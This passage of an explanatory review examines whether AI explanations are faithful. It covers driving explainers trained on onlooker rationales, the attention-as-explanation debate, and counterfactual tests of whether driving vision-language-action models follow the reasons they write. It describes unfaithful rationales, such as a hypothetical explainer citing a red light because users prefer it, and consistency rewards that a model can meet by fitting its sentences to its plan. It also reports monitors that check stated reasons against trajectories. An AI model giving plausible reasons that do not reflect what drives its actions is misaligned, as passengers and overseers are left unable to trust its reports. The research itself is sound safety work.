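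Kim and colleagues trained the controller and then froze it, so the penalty changes only the generator's attention map. The explanation cannot affect the driving either, although it can in later models that write a reason before they steer. All three versions therefore produce post hoc rationales, including the two that Kim and colleagues call introspective. They distinguish those two by the information used to generate the explanation, not by when it is written.

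### Reasons from imaginary driving instructors

To train and test the generator, Kim and colleagues collected the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X). It contains 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, each about 40 seconds long, with more than 26,000 annotated activities. The annotators, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, knew US driving rules and imagined that they were driving instructors. They marked the start and end of each activity and wrote separately what the driver was doing and why.

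The reasons therefore come from neither the driver nor the controller. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the annotations post hoc rationalizations. They defend them by arguing that the scene usually contains enough evidence to explain the action. For example, a sign for a right turn explains a right turn even if nobody knows what the driver was thinking. They also write that the real ground truth would be an explanation of how the controller chose its action, which people currently cannot give.

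Two annotators often gave similar reasons. Kim and colleagues compared 165 clips for which both annotators had described the action in identical words, such as "the car slows down". The two annotators' reasons had a CIDEr similarity score of 200.72. When one reason was instead taken from a different video with the same description, the score was 136.72, about two thirds as high. So much of the agreement comes from stock reasons that suit an action wherever it happens. The word "traffic" and its variants occur 7,486 times in the dataset's explanations, and "light" 6,116 times. Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Blocks*, analysed the grammar of these explanations and found that they draw on a limited set of reusable patterns.

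*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (Kühn, Omeiza and Kunze, 2023) uses SAX, a London dataset in which drivers commented aloud as they drove. Annotators used this commentary and their own judgment to mark which road users had influenced the driver. On Ericsson and Simon's account, the drivers' remarks should be more accurate than an onlooker's guess, but they still give the driver's reasons rather than the controller's.

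### Scores and ratings

Kim and colleagues scored the explanations with CIDEr-D and reported the scores as percentages, so 69.52 means 0.6952 on a scale that goes up to 10. They also had people rate explanations for 250 randomly chosen clips. Three people rated each explanation, and it counted as correct if at least two judged it correct, with or without specific detail.

| Version | CIDEr-D, $\lambda_c=0$ | CIDEr-D, $\lambda_c=100$ | Rated correct | Clips out of 250 |
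|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tie | 61.99 | not reported | 64.0% | 160 |
| Shared map | 62.24 | 66.09 | 62.4% | 156 |
| Separate map with penalty | 64.19 | 69.52 | 66.0% | 165 |

The best tied model scored 7.5 points more than the untied one, but the tie may not account for the whole difference. Without the penalty that made the controller's attention map sparser, the difference was only 2.2 points. Kim and colleagues do not report an untied model with the sparser controller.

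The ratings are even closer. The best tied model beat the untied one by five clips, and the model with the shared map did worse than the untied one by four. Differences of this size could easily come from the choice of clips. Kim and colleagues suggest that the shared map may cause errors in the generator's explanations because it includes places where a stop sign could have been but was not. All three versions described what the car was doing much more accurately than they explained why, with more than 90 percent of descriptions rated correct.

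Scores of this kind also depend heavily on how the annotators write. Kühn and colleagues rebuilt the shared-map model and trained it on the 70 percent of BDD-X that was available to them. Its explanations reached a BLEU score of 0.33 percent, and they found no completely correct sentence among the samples they examined. The same design reached 41.11 percent on SAX, whose standardised sentences use only 34 different words. They attribute the higher scores partly to this uniform wording. Free wording remains difficult for newer models, and the best generator reached only 3.6 percent on *NARRATE* (2026), a dataset of driving in Australia with naturalistic driver explanations.

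Neither CIDEr-D nor the judges tested faithfulness. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical faulty car that stops whenever it rains, and a separate explanation model that has learned to cite a red light because users prefer that answer. BDD-X could train a generator to make the same error, because an annotator who watches the car stop at a red light in the rain will write about the light. The judges will see the light too, so a faithful sentence about the rain would score worse on both measures.

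Kim and colleagues compared the automatic scores and concluded that explanations were more plausible to people when the generator relied more on the controller's state, which they called "a good sign". This suggests that the controller, which learned from human drivers, gives weight to things that people mention. But an attention map could help a generator find things worth mentioning even if those things had no effect on the driving.

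The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that BLEU, CIDEr and similar scores are still common for text about driving, along with human preference ratings for explanations in the BDD-X format. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) found that e-ViL, an established benchmark for models that explain their answers about images, also lacked a score for faithfulness.

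### The slow vehicle and the right turn

In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the controller's attention map covers a vehicle in front of the car, and the tied models write "because the car in front is moving slowly". The untied generator, whose attention map misses the vehicle, writes "because it's turning to the right". Someone who reads the first explanation will expect the car to speed up once the vehicle ahead has gone, while someone who reads the second will expect it to stay slow until it has made the turn.

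Tying the explanation to the controller's attention can therefore change the stated reason, but the example does not establish that the tied generator's reason is the true one. The controller also received navigational information and measurements of the car's motion, and an attention map of the image cannot show their influence. If the navigational information indicated a right turn, the controller might have slowed down for the turn while its map was brightest on the vehicle. The untied generator would then have been right by luck. An experimenter could erase the vehicle from the frames and check whether the predicted acceleration changes, but Kim and colleagues report no such test.

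Even if the vehicle was the cause, the attention map does not show which of the vehicle's features the controller responded to. The brake lights and the vehicle's growing size are both visible in roughly the same region of the image. The difference matters to a passenger because a controller that responds only to brake lights may run into a car whose lights are broken.

### Attended regions that change nothing

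A year earlier, two members of the same team, Kim and Canny (2017), measured how often a controller's attention falls on things that do not affect its output. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, they trained a similar network to steer. They sampled points from its attention map, grouped nearby points into blobs, and erased the blobs from the picture one at a time. If erasing a blob barely changed the steering prediction, they classified the blob as spurious and removed it from the map that a user would see. They called this intervention test causal filtering.

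On one dataset 62 percent of the blobs were spurious, meaning that erasing them had no effect on the network's output, and on another 58 percent were. Kim and Canny explain that an attention network has to pass on every region that might matter, and later layers then decide which ones do. Their network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs usually stand. An erased patch is itself an unusual sight on a road, so the network may respond to the patch. That would make some spurious blobs look causal, but it would not account for the large share that had no effect.

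The 2018 system used maps without this filtering, which Kim and colleagues left for future work. They write that regions that remain after filtering necessarily have a causal effect on the controller, "whereas unfiltered attention regions may not". By their definition, an introspective explanation represents a causal relationship, but their generator was tied to a map of possible causes, many of which may have had no effect on the controller.

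Language model researchers have argued about the same problem. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much a slight change in an input would change the output. They also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions. If the same is true of a driving controller, the alignment penalty pulls the generator towards one attention map when another would have produced the same driving.

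Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. The alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test they designed, which suggests that the learned weights are less arbitrary than they seemed. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argued that the formal arguments against attention are wrong. They isolated a part of the weights, which they call efficient attention, and report that it has a causal role in predictions for language tasks that depend on context.

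How much attention weights matter also depends on the task. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the evidence came from text classifiers, where even random weights do little harm, while translation gets much worse if every word has the same weight. A driving controller may be more like a translator, since what it uses of the picture passes through the weighted sum. But when Kim and Canny tested driving networks directly, most of the blobs still made no difference. With another driving network, *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) found that plain attention gave vague maps that did not make the model easier to interpret.

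### Switching off a unit and reading the sentence again

Causal filtering would correct the attention map, but the written explanation could still be wrong, because a generator can receive accurate information about a policy and still write the explanation that usually accompanies the scene. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an intervention test for this problem on a system that recognises emotions in photographs of faces.

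Their system describes a face by its action units, which are elementary muscle movements. Unit 6 raises the cheeks, for example, and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the mouth. An encoder turns the photograph into a vector *z* with one number between 0 and 1 for each unit, and a small network predicts the emotion from *z*. A language model then writes which units the face shows and which emotion they indicate. Because each number in *z* represents a named movement, the researchers could set one to zero and check whether the movement's name disappeared from the text.

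Huynh and colleagues first trained the language model to name the active units, with no other constraint. When they switched off a unit, the model removed it from the rationale only 6 percent of the time. They conclude that the model was choosing names from learned patterns of which units tend to occur together and with which emotions. A happy face usually has raised cheeks, so the model mentioned the cheeks whether or not *z* registered them.

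They then constrained the generator. Before a language model chooses its next word, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Huynh and colleagues gave each action unit its own symbol in the vocabulary, and adjusted that symbol's logit $\ell_k$ by the unit's value $z_k$:

$$\ell'_k=\ell_k+\beta\,\min\!\left(z_k-\tfrac12,\;0\right)$$

A unit with a value of 0.5 or more keeps its score. If the constant $\beta$ were 20, for example, switching a unit off would lower its logit by 10, dividing its odds relative to any other word by about 22,000. The researchers also inserted the emotion that the small network had predicted, instead of letting the language model choose one.

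With these changes, switching off a unit that mattered for the emotion removed it from the text 62 percent of the time, on average over five training runs. Switching off an irrelevant unit left the relevant ones in the text 64 percent of the time. In a separate test with one run for each of two language models, the removal rates were 77 and 79 percent. Huynh and colleagues claim in their discussion that the constraint removes a unit "whenever it is ablated", but these figures don't support so strong a claim. They attribute part of the shortfall to rationales that never named the unit, since it could not disappear from those. If they counted the 6 percent in the same way, that figure slightly understates the unconstrained model's performance.

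The constraint makes the text follow *z*, but a faithful explanation also needs the named units to drive the prediction. Huynh and colleagues addressed this at an earlier stage, by training the system to follow a graph of which units should cause which emotions. Switching off a cause had to lower the score for its emotion, while switching off any other unit had to leave the score unchanged. This training changed the policy to suit the explanation, and it made the system slightly less accurate on a related task, detecting pain.

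The constraint allows the text to name any active unit, including one that had no part in the prediction, so naming a unit does not show that it caused the prediction. The paper quotes as typical a rationale that lists units 26, 12 and 24 as characteristic of happiness, but its standard description of happiness contains only units 6 and 12.

This experiment used faces, a small language model and template-based sentences, so the 6 percent figure is not a precise estimate for cars. But the experiment does show that a generator can be connected to a policy's internal state and hardly use it. The published scores for the driving system cannot rule this out. Kim and colleagues could have run a similar test by setting the attention weight on the vehicle ahead to zero and checking whether the explanation changed.

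The same constraint would have been harder to add to the driving controller, because the constraint needs named internal quantities. The controller describes 240 regions with unlabelled numbers, none of which stands for a red light. The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) found a related gap in the data, with nearly all driving datasets lacking records of a vehicle's intermediate steps, such as its planning. It argued that using such records could make explanations more faithful.

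*Hint-AD* (2024) connects a text generator to driving models that do have intermediate steps. The generator receives vectors for the objects that the model is tracking, their expected motion and the car's own plan. During training it also gets extra examples that match language to these intermediate results. A constraint could in principle stop the generator from mentioning a pedestrian whom the driving model had not detected, but *Hint-AD* relies on training to align the words with the model, as Huynh and colleagues did before they added their constraint. The same test would therefore suit *Hint-AD*: delete a tracked pedestrian from the model's internal state and see whether the generated sentence still mentions one.

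## Driving models that write a reason before they steer

The explanation generators of 2018 were post hoc, describing a course the controller had already chosen. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes text and outputs a movement. Several recent driving models of this kind write the text first and compute the car's trajectory from both the text and the images, so the written reason may be part of what makes the car slow down or turn.

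### From a sentence to a trajectory

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It writes one sentence, which NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. A typical sentence is "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." Each training example is a sequence of four parts:

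$$[\,o_{\text{image}},\; o_{\text{egomotion}},\; \text{Reason},\; \tau\,]$$

The model learns to predict the reason from the images and the car's motion, and to predict the trajectory $\tau$ from the images, the motion and the reason. The trajectory is a list of 64 positions and headings, a tenth of a second apart.

A language model writes the sentence, and a second network, a diffusion decoder, produces the trajectory by gradually turning random numbers into a plan. During training, the developers mix random numbers $x_0$ with the accelerations and curvatures $x_1$ of a recorded drive, in a proportion $\alpha$ that varies between 0 and 1:

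$$x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,x_0+\alpha\,x_1$$

The decoder takes the mixture and the language model's internal state as input and is trained to predict the difference $x_1-x_0$. While the car is driving, the decoder starts with random numbers and uses its predictions to adjust them step by step into a plausible set of accelerations and curvatures. A simple formula for vehicle motion converts these into a path. The language model's internal state contains information about both the images and the sentence, and nothing in this design forces the decoder to use the sentence.

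AutoVLA, a model from another group, puts words and movements into a single sequence. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes its vocabulary as containing a codebook of short physical movements alongside ordinary words. After writing its reasoning, AutoVLA outputs movement symbols, each of which depends on all the text before it. One way to make such a codebook, shown in *AutoVLA-D* (2026), is to split each step of a recorded trajectory into forward motion, sideways motion and rotation, and divide the usual range of each into equal bins.

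Writing text slows a driving model's planning. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) reports that AutoVLA needed 9.31 seconds per plan when it wrote its waypoints as text and 3.95 seconds when it used movement symbols. Further training with reinforcement learning reduced this to 1.31 seconds.

ORION, a third model, answers several rounds of questions about the scene in writing. Its planner then receives a vector from the language model instead of the written answers, so the connection between words and movement is less direct than in AutoVLA.

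### Reasons for recorded drives

To train Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA built a dataset of short driving clips with a reason for each. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier datasets for giving vague advice, such as to be cautious, and irrelevant causes, such as sunny weather. Some reasons in those datasets also referred to events that had not yet happened at the time of the decision, because annotators had watched the whole clip. The Frogger generator of 2017 had a similar problem, since its input included the state after the move.

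NVIDIA's procedure first selects clips in which the car makes a clear decision and marks the moment just before it. A labeller, either a person or an automatic system, then lists the things visible up to that moment that influenced the decision. The labeller also chooses at most one decision about speed, from a closed list of seven, and at most one about direction, from a closed list of eight. One option is an "in-lane nudge", a temporary shift within the lane to leave more room around a hazard. The last step combines the decision and its causes into a sentence.

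These rules make the sentences more specific and keep future events out of them. But the reasons still come from an onlooker rather than the driver, as in BDD-X.

*Alpamayo-R1* presents the written reason as both an explanation and a working part of the driving system. Compared with a version that only predicted trajectories, the model planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases and, in simulation, left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. These gains suggest that learning to give reasons improved the driving, but they do not establish that a particular sentence affects a particular trajectory. Training on reasons could improve the network's internal representation of a scene even if the decoder did not use the words. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* lists interpretability as a clear advantage of such systems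 and the alignment of reasoning with continuous control as an unsolved problem.

### Five ways to change the reason

Manalu and colleagues at the Korean institute KAIST directly tested the connection between reasoning and trajectory in AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning for a scene and recorded the resulting trajectory. They then edited the reasoning in five different ways and had the model plan again with each edited version, keeping the images and all other inputs the same.

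| Edit | Text the model receives instead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | An empty string |
| Filler | Meaningless symbols of the same length | Rows of dots |
| Swap | The decision sentence from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to follow a car |
| Reversal | A language model's rewrite with a different decision | Nudging left round a truck becomes nudging right |
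| Negation | A fixed template that denies the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the way is clear |

They measured the change by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between corresponding points of two trajectories:

$$\mathrm{ADE}(a,a')=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\lVert w_i-w'_i\rVert$$

Here $w_i$ and $w'_i$ are the positions at step *i* and *H* is the number of steps. Researchers normally use ADE to compare a planned trajectory with a human driver's. Manalu and colleagues used it to compare two plans by the same model, so a larger value means the edit moved the plan further, not that the plan got worse.

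A model might also react to a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone. To allow for this, the researchers had a language model paraphrase each piece of reasoning, and subtracted the response to the paraphrase from the response to the edit:

$$\Delta_T=\mathrm{ADE}(a_T,a_{\text{self}})-\mathrm{ADE}(a_{\text{paraphrase}},a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the trajectory the model produces after its unedited text, and $a_T$ is the trajectory it produces after edit *T*. If a reversal moved the trajectory by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3 m, the researchers would attribute the 0.6 m difference to the change in meaning.

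Finally, to get a scale for each model, they blanked the camera images and measured how far the plan moved. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset of annotated city driving, and 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of real drives. The results below are average displacements in metres, with the paraphrase response subtracted from the columns for the five edits.

| Model and test set | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Reversal | Negation | Cameras blanked |
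|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Reversing Alpamayo-1.5's decision moved its plan by 0.639 m, roughly 19 percent of the 3.28 m change caused by blanking the cameras. This was the largest effect of a changed decision on any of the four models.

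AutoVLA responded more to missing reasoning than to wrong reasoning. On DriveLM, deleting the reasoning had 19 percent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while reversing it had 8 percent and negating it had less than 1 percent. The pattern was similar on PhysicalAI-AV. ORION's plan moved no further when its reasoning was reversed than when it was paraphrased.

Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting the sentence changed the plan about as little as paraphrasing it did, but all three edits that changed the decision had a clear effect. The model can apparently plan a route from the images and the car's motion alone, but a wrong sentence can still change the plan. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to reversals but hardly at all to swaps or negations, even though these also changed the decision.

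Whether 19 percent is a weak effect depends on the manoeuvre. If a car was going to drift half a metre to the left and, after a reversal, drifts half a metre to the right, the gap between the two plans grows steadily to 1 m. The average displacement is then only 0.5 m, although the car has followed the new text completely. But a car that brakes evenly from 10 metres per second to a halt in 6.4 seconds is on average about 10.7 m behind one that keeps its speed. If a tenth of the scenes involved such a change and the car followed the text, those scenes alone would raise the overall average by more than a metre. The measured 0.639 m would therefore fit a model that often follows the text when it changes a small sideways movement, but seldom starts or cancels a full stop because of it. Manalu and colleagues report averages over all scenes, so this is a guess.

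A model is sometimes right to respond weakly to an inserted reason. If a pedestrian is on the crossing and an experimenter inserts a sentence saying the way is clear, the car should still brake. But when such a model writes on its own that it is yielding to a pedestrian, a passenger can't conclude that the sentence made the car brake.

### Going to the side it named

Manalu and colleagues also checked the unedited outputs. For scenes in which a model had written that it would go left or right, they checked which side the planned trajectory ended on.

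| Model and test set | Ended on the stated side | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

ORION named a side too rarely to give a result. The other three models rank in almost the reverse of their order in the editing test. AutoVLA mostly does what it has written, although the content of the text has little effect on its driving. Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to the content, but its endpoint matches the stated direction about half the time, as would be expected by chance.

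AutoVLA's result shows reasoning–action consistency without much causal influence. The model receives a driving instruction along with the images, and these inputs can determine both the words and the movement. If the instruction is to turn left, AutoVLA can write that it will turn left and then do so, even though it would also have turned left after most other texts. A passenger could still use the text to anticipate the turn, but it would be less reliable for predicting what the car would do if the stated reason no longer applied.

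The low scores of the two Alpamayo models are harder to interpret, because the endpoint is a poor measure of a small manoeuvre. NVIDIA defines a nudge as temporary, so a car that moves left around a parked van and returns to the middle of its lane within six seconds may end up slightly to the right of where it started.

Curved roads cause a larger error. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because a trash bin was sticking out into its lane. The trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. But the road curved to the right, and relative to the lane the car had moved from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. The car had moved left as the model wrote, but the endpoint test would count this as a contradiction.

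A model could carry out every stated manoeuvre and still score close to half if most of them were nudges, on roads that bend left as often as right. The 7 m gap for AutoVLA suggests that its "left" and "right" usually referred to turns at junctions, which are easy to detect from the endpoint. So the test may not have been equivalent for the two families of models. But if the Alpamayo models had often announced full turns and made them, their endpoints would have been far more than 0.27 m apart.

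Yu and colleagues showed people the road and 100 pairs of sentences and trajectories from Alpamayo-1.5, and the people judged 74 of the pairs consistent. The sample included easy cases, such as staying in lane, and left out sentences that misdescribed the scene, so 74 percent is probably an overestimate of how often the model carries out a stated change of direction. The 46 percent from the endpoint test is probably an underestimate.

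### Taking the truck out of the picture

Manalu and colleagues changed the scene instead of the text. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera image in which it appeared. Their image editor also removed shadows and reflections, and five people rated its results 4.61 out of 5 on average for realism and completeness. The model then wrote a new reason and planned a new trajectory. The researchers prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

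None of the models kept citing the object after it was removed. By contrast, the unconstrained emotion system of Huynh and colleagues usually kept naming a facial movement after the researchers had switched it off. The driving models' sentences therefore depend on what is in the picture, but they may not report what caused the action. A model that names whatever large object is nearby would also stop mentioning the truck once it was gone.

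The new trajectory did not always match the new sentence. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a truck on the left. Without the truck, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed roughly the same. Both plans were for the same stretch of road, so a bend in the road can't explain the mismatch. Manalu and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but do not count them.

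### Studies that find the reasoning inert

A month earlier, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *CausalDriveBench*. They labelled the visible objects in 850 city scenes by their effect on the car. At a junction, for example, a green light is active because it is why the car is moving. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb is dormant because she would matter only if she stepped out, and a parked car off to the side is a distractor. From these labels they produced 7,285 questions, along with 1,000 reference trajectories for altered versions of the scenes.

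Across 13 models, answer accuracy was almost uncorrelated (−0.1) with the error of ordinary planned trajectories. Alpamayo-1.5 answered only 37 percent of the questions correctly, below the 46 percent expected from guessing, although its trajectories were among the more accurate. Chembu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their program could not read it, so some of the low scores may come from unusual phrasing. Comparing models also cannot show whether one model's plan depends on its own text, because a model might understand causes poorly and still plan according to its mistaken reasons.

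They also tested this directly by replacing the models' reasoning with rationales that called for incompatible actions. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory did not change, even when they hid some of its other inputs. But they did this for a single scene, and present it as proof that such a case exists. Even with the KAIST average of 0.639 m, the plan could stay the same in many scenes.

Xurui Song and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this kind of independence is common. According to Manalu and colleagues, Song's team trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images and background text. Planning stayed good without the reasoning and even without the images, but got worse without the background text. Song's team proposed the Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the model does not use it to get from the scene to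 the plan.

Their experiment shows that a model can learn to plan without writing reasons, but not whether a model that does write them is influenced by them. Deleting the reason Alpamayo-1.5 writes changes almost nothing, but reversing it changes the plan, so a reason can influence the model even though the model hardly needs it. The hypothesis therefore fits ORION better than Alpamayo-1.5. Yu and colleagues report that a simulator study, VLADriveBench, also found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shaped its actions, whereas ORION's had no causal role.

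All these studies agree that a sensible reason next to a good trajectory doesn't show that the two are connected. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the models. ORION's planner never receives the written words, so it is unsurprising that reversing them doesn't affect its output. The choice of scenes seems to matter less, at least for AutoVLA, which showed the same pattern on both test sets.

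The method of inserting text may also affect the results. Manalu and colleagues kept each model's usual format, edited the part that stated the decision, and put the paraphrase through the same procedure as the edits. Chembu and colleagues replaced whole rationales, in some runs with other inputs hidden, which may take a model further from its training data. Nobody has yet applied both procedures to the same model and the same large set of scenes, so it is unknown how much of the difference in results is due to the method.

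The contrast between the two Alpamayo models is more suggestive, because Manalu and colleagues state that the models share an architecture and that only Alpamayo-1.5 had reinforcement learning after its supervised training. If so, reinforcement learning is the most likely reason Alpamayo-1.5 is more sensitive to swaps and negations. But NVIDIA's paper on Alpamayo-R1 describes a reinforcement learning stage for that model too, so both accounts can be right only if Manalu and colleagues downloaded a different version from the one in the paper.

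### Rewarding agreement in training

NVIDIA used the reinforcement learning stage to make the model's written reasons match its driving more closely. It rewarded the model for the quality of its reasoning, as judged by another reasoning model, and for consistency between the written reason and the trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reasoning quality rose by 45 percent on the judge's scores and consistency by 37 percent.

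How much these gains mean depends on how well the reward detects a mismatch between the sentence and the trajectory. Yu and colleagues reconstructed NVIDIA's consistency check from its published description. One program translates phrases in the sentence into labels such as "accelerate" or "turn left", another derives labels from the trajectory's speed and curvature, and a third compares the two lists. The reconstruction caught nine of the 26 sentence-trajectory pairs that people had judged inconsistent, and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 consistent pairs. NVIDIA's own version may be more accurate, but if it makes similar errors, training will sometimes reward a model when its sentence and trajectory contradict each other and penalise it when they agree.

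Even a perfect check would reward only agreement between the sentence and the plan. A model could earn the reward by making its plan follow the sentence, or by writing sentences that better fit the plan it would have made anyway. AutoVLA already comes close to the second. Yu and colleagues also summarise a study by Matthew Foutter and colleagues, in which people evaluated Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. In response, Foutter's group trained a separate critic to score faithfulness and used those scores as the reward.

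### Checking the words against the plan on the road

Another approach is to assume that a model will sometimes contradict what it wrote, and to detect when it does. Yu and colleagues treat the written sentence as a specification. If the model writes that the car will keep its lane but the planned trajectory crosses the line, a monitor can raise an alarm before the car reaches it.

They collected 150 pairs from Alpamayo-1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real streets, and first assessed the sentences without looking at the trajectories. Fifty sentences were unreliable, and 43 of those misdescribed the scene or made claims that the images didn't support. One was an instruction to keep a distance from a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 52 sentences about following another car, 40 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

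The researchers compared several monitors on the 100 reliable sentences. In most of them, a language model received the sentence and a list of points on the trajectory, and scored how well the two agreed from 1 to 5. The best kind of monitor also included the car's distance from the centre of its lane, calculated from a detailed map, so the language model could distinguish a nudge from a bend in the road.

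| Evidence for the monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | none | 9 | 13 |
| Trajectory points | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Points and lane position | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 |
| Points and lane position | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 |
| Points and lane position | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 |

Lane information helped every judge tested. Qwen3.5-4B did better with it than the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 did without it.

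People also judged 27 percent of the trajectories that contradicted their sentence to be unsafe, compared with 3 percent of the consistent ones. Of the 100 trajectories, nine were judged unsafe, and seven of those contradicted their sentence. The other two did exactly what the model had written, so comparing the trajectory with the sentence could not catch them.

Speed is a practical obstacle, because Alpamayo-1.5 makes a new plan every tenth of a second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another of the judges, typically needed 3.75 seconds for a verdict with lane information, and Qwen3.5-4B needed 30.5 seconds. Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities without writing any text, took 0.102 seconds but had the most false alarms of the four judges. Waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of Qwen's alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 percent, but lowered the share of mismatches it caught from 88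 to 60 percent.

In these tests, people had removed the unreliable third of the sentences. A monitor in a real car would also encounter those, and a sensible trajectory that departs from a bad sentence would set it off. The human labels are uncertain, since one annotator supplied most of them. The monitor also checks only whether the sentence and the trajectory are consistent, so a car whose written reasons never influenced its steering could pass every time.

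### Keeping the language in the training data

If long explanations are slow to write and only loosely connected to the movement, developers can build a model that drives without writing them. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, uses language to prepare the training data and short codes on the road. The developers' software identifies what the car did from a recorded trajectory and prompts several vision-language models for the reason. It picks the reason with the most agreement among their answers and converts it, together with the action, into two to six codes from a fixed list. A right turn near a pedestrian might become RIGHT_TURN_PREPARE, DECELERATE and HAZARD_YIELD. The driving model learns to predict these codes from the scene and then use them to plan a trajectory.

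XPeng compared the result with otherwise similar models that either used no reasoning or wrote out a rationale. Errors are measured in metres against what the human driver did.

| Error | No reasoning | Written rationale | Short codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, averaged over 6 seconds, general driving | 1.65 | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| Sideways, after 6 seconds, general driving | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Sideways, after 6 seconds, lane changes | 1.62 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

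For lane changes, a written rationale already gave most of the improvement. In general driving, it slightly increased the sideways error, while the codes reduced it. The difference in speed was larger. XPeng's system has 83 milliseconds to produce each plan. The developers estimate that a rationale of 80 tokens (words or parts of words) takes 279 to 307 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, and six codes take 39 to 66.

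The codes are less informative to a passenger. HAZARD_YIELD means that the car will give way, but doesn't specify to whom, and the reasons behind the codes are still other models' guesses about recorded driving. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) go further with robot arms and replace text with vectors that nobody can read. They argue that language is too coarse for controlling movement.

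Short codes would at least make the KAIST experiment easier to repeat. An experimenter could replace the code for a left lane change with the code for a right one, keep everything else the same, and check the car's planned path. *XCoT-VLA* reports accuracy and speed, but no such test.

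## Agents with an explicit plan: Cicero in Diplomacy, and explanations read from a goal tree

The driving models compute a path that may not depend on the reason they have written. Other agents contain an explicit plan, which a program uses both to choose the action and to produce the words. The best-known example is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. If two equally supported units try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so players need allies. They can break their agreements, but if Germany tells England that it will move to Sweden, anyone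 can compare the message with the order Germany submits a few minutes later.

### From orders to messages

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero's two main components. A planning module predicts what the other players will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's orders. A dialogue model, a sequence-to-sequence network with 2.7 billion parameters, writes the messages. Its input includes the conversation, the board and an "intent", meaning the orders Cicero plans for itself and those it aims to get from the recipient.

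The planner chooses Cicero's orders *a* by this rule:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\;\big[\,u(a,\pi)+\lambda\log\tau(a)\,\big]$$

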